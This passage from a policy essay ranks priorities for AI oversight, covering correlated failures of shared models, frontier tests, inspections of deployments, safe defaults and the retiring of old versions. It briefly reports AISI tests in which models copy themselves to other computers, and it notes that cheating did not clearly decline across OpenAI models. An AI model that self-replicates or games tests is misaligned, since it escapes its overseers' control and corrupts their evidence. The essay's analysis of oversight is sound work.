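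Expected harm can understate the danger when many organisations depend on one model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, and each hospital's system fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 25. If all the hospitals use one model that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 have a failure on one day in 100 and none do on the other days. Both cases average ten failures a day, but hospitals can send patients to their neighbours only if the neighbours' systems are still working.

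The shared model should therefore count in the formula as one system with a very large possible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. To find the models that many products share, assessors need data on market share more than on ability. Such data would show, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominated OpenRouter in early 2025. Tight limits on who may release powerful models could increase the risk, because more products would then depend on the few that remain.

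The risk of losing control of a model inside a laboratory depends little on what customers use. AISI found that success rates on its simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. To judge this risk, assessors need to know which internal systems an agent can reach and who would notice if it misbehaved.

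In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced system defies its developer's intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the matter. If the comparison is right, it supports testing internal models more, because that is how researchers would get the equivalent measurements.

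### Where oversight effort should go

Frontier tests should come first, because other measures depend on knowing which abilities to expect. Running an automated test is cheap. A full attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks costs less than $100. Setting up the tests is harder, because specialists have to design them and developers have to grant access. Both sides of the debate support this priority. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems among the policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they plan to turn their ranking of AI agents into such a system.

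The main objection is that tests miss some capabilities. AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do. A worrying result is therefore strong evidence of danger, much stronger than a reassuring result is of safety.

The second priority is to test again when open-weight models reach a level that an agency has named in advance. That level could be, for example, taking full control of the target in half of the ExploitBench tasks, which the best American models had roughly achieved by the summer of 2026. It should concern a specific skill, because general ability can be misleading, as it was for Kimi K3. When a model reaches the level, evaluators would test it with its refusals removed and with the best available tools, and governments would begin steps they had prepared, such as shorter deadlines for installing security fixes.

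CAISI published its first results on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, which shows that the timing is feasible. Each important release requires a few weeks of an expert team's time, plus the servers.

One objection to testing models after release is that nobody can recall the weights by then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes assessing models before release and making them only as open as the results justify. That would prevent more harm, but it needs the developer's consent or a law that applies to the developer. Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights suggests that some developers will accept a short wait. Without such consent, a test after release can still show defenders that they have no time left to prepare.

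Inspecting a random sample of deployed systems, with more drawn from high-stakes uses, would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Inspectors would record each system's model version, local tests, human checks and any known failures. A simple random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of systems that lack a given precaution to within about five percentage points. If each inspection cost $5,000 (an invented figure), inspecting all 400 would cost $2 million.

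Such a sample would reveal little about rare failures. If one system in a thousand causes serious harm each year, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 does. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on precautions, near misses and everyday error rates. The main objection is that nobody has a list of private AI systems to draw from, and companies won't welcome inspectors. The US federal inventory, which lists more than 3,600 uses of AI, would be a good place to start.

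Safe defaults are probably the easiest way to protect many users. A vendor could switch on logging, require a person to approve payments, and give an agent access only to the files it needs. If such defaults prevented a fifth of the harm from the million ordinary deployments in the example, they would save $2 million a year with little effort from each customer. But users would have to click more, and the defaults would block some harmless requests.

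Defaults give vendors more control over how other organisations work, and critics can fairly object to that. A vendor knows less about a hospital's patients than the hospital does, and one bad default can cause the same failure everywhere it is used. Customers should therefore be able to change a default, preferably with a record of who did so and why. Defaults also do less for self-hosted models, whose owners have to manage access controls and logging themselves (eWeek, *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*).

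Retiring old versions generally deserves the lowest priority of the five. It removes systems that nobody maintains and lets developers concentrate their security work on fewer models. But each replacement requires new validation. If that costs a hospital $50,000 and a version lasts 16 months, the hospital pays an average of $37,500 a year for validation.

A newer version isn't always safer. AISI found no clear decline in cheating across three successive OpenAI models, and a simple old statistical tool may be easier to check than its replacement. A better rule than retiring systems by age would let a deployer keep an old version for as long as someone monitors it, fixes its security problems and repeats the local tests. Developers can't switch off downloaded copies, so for self-hosted systems the purchase contract or the law would have to impose this condition.
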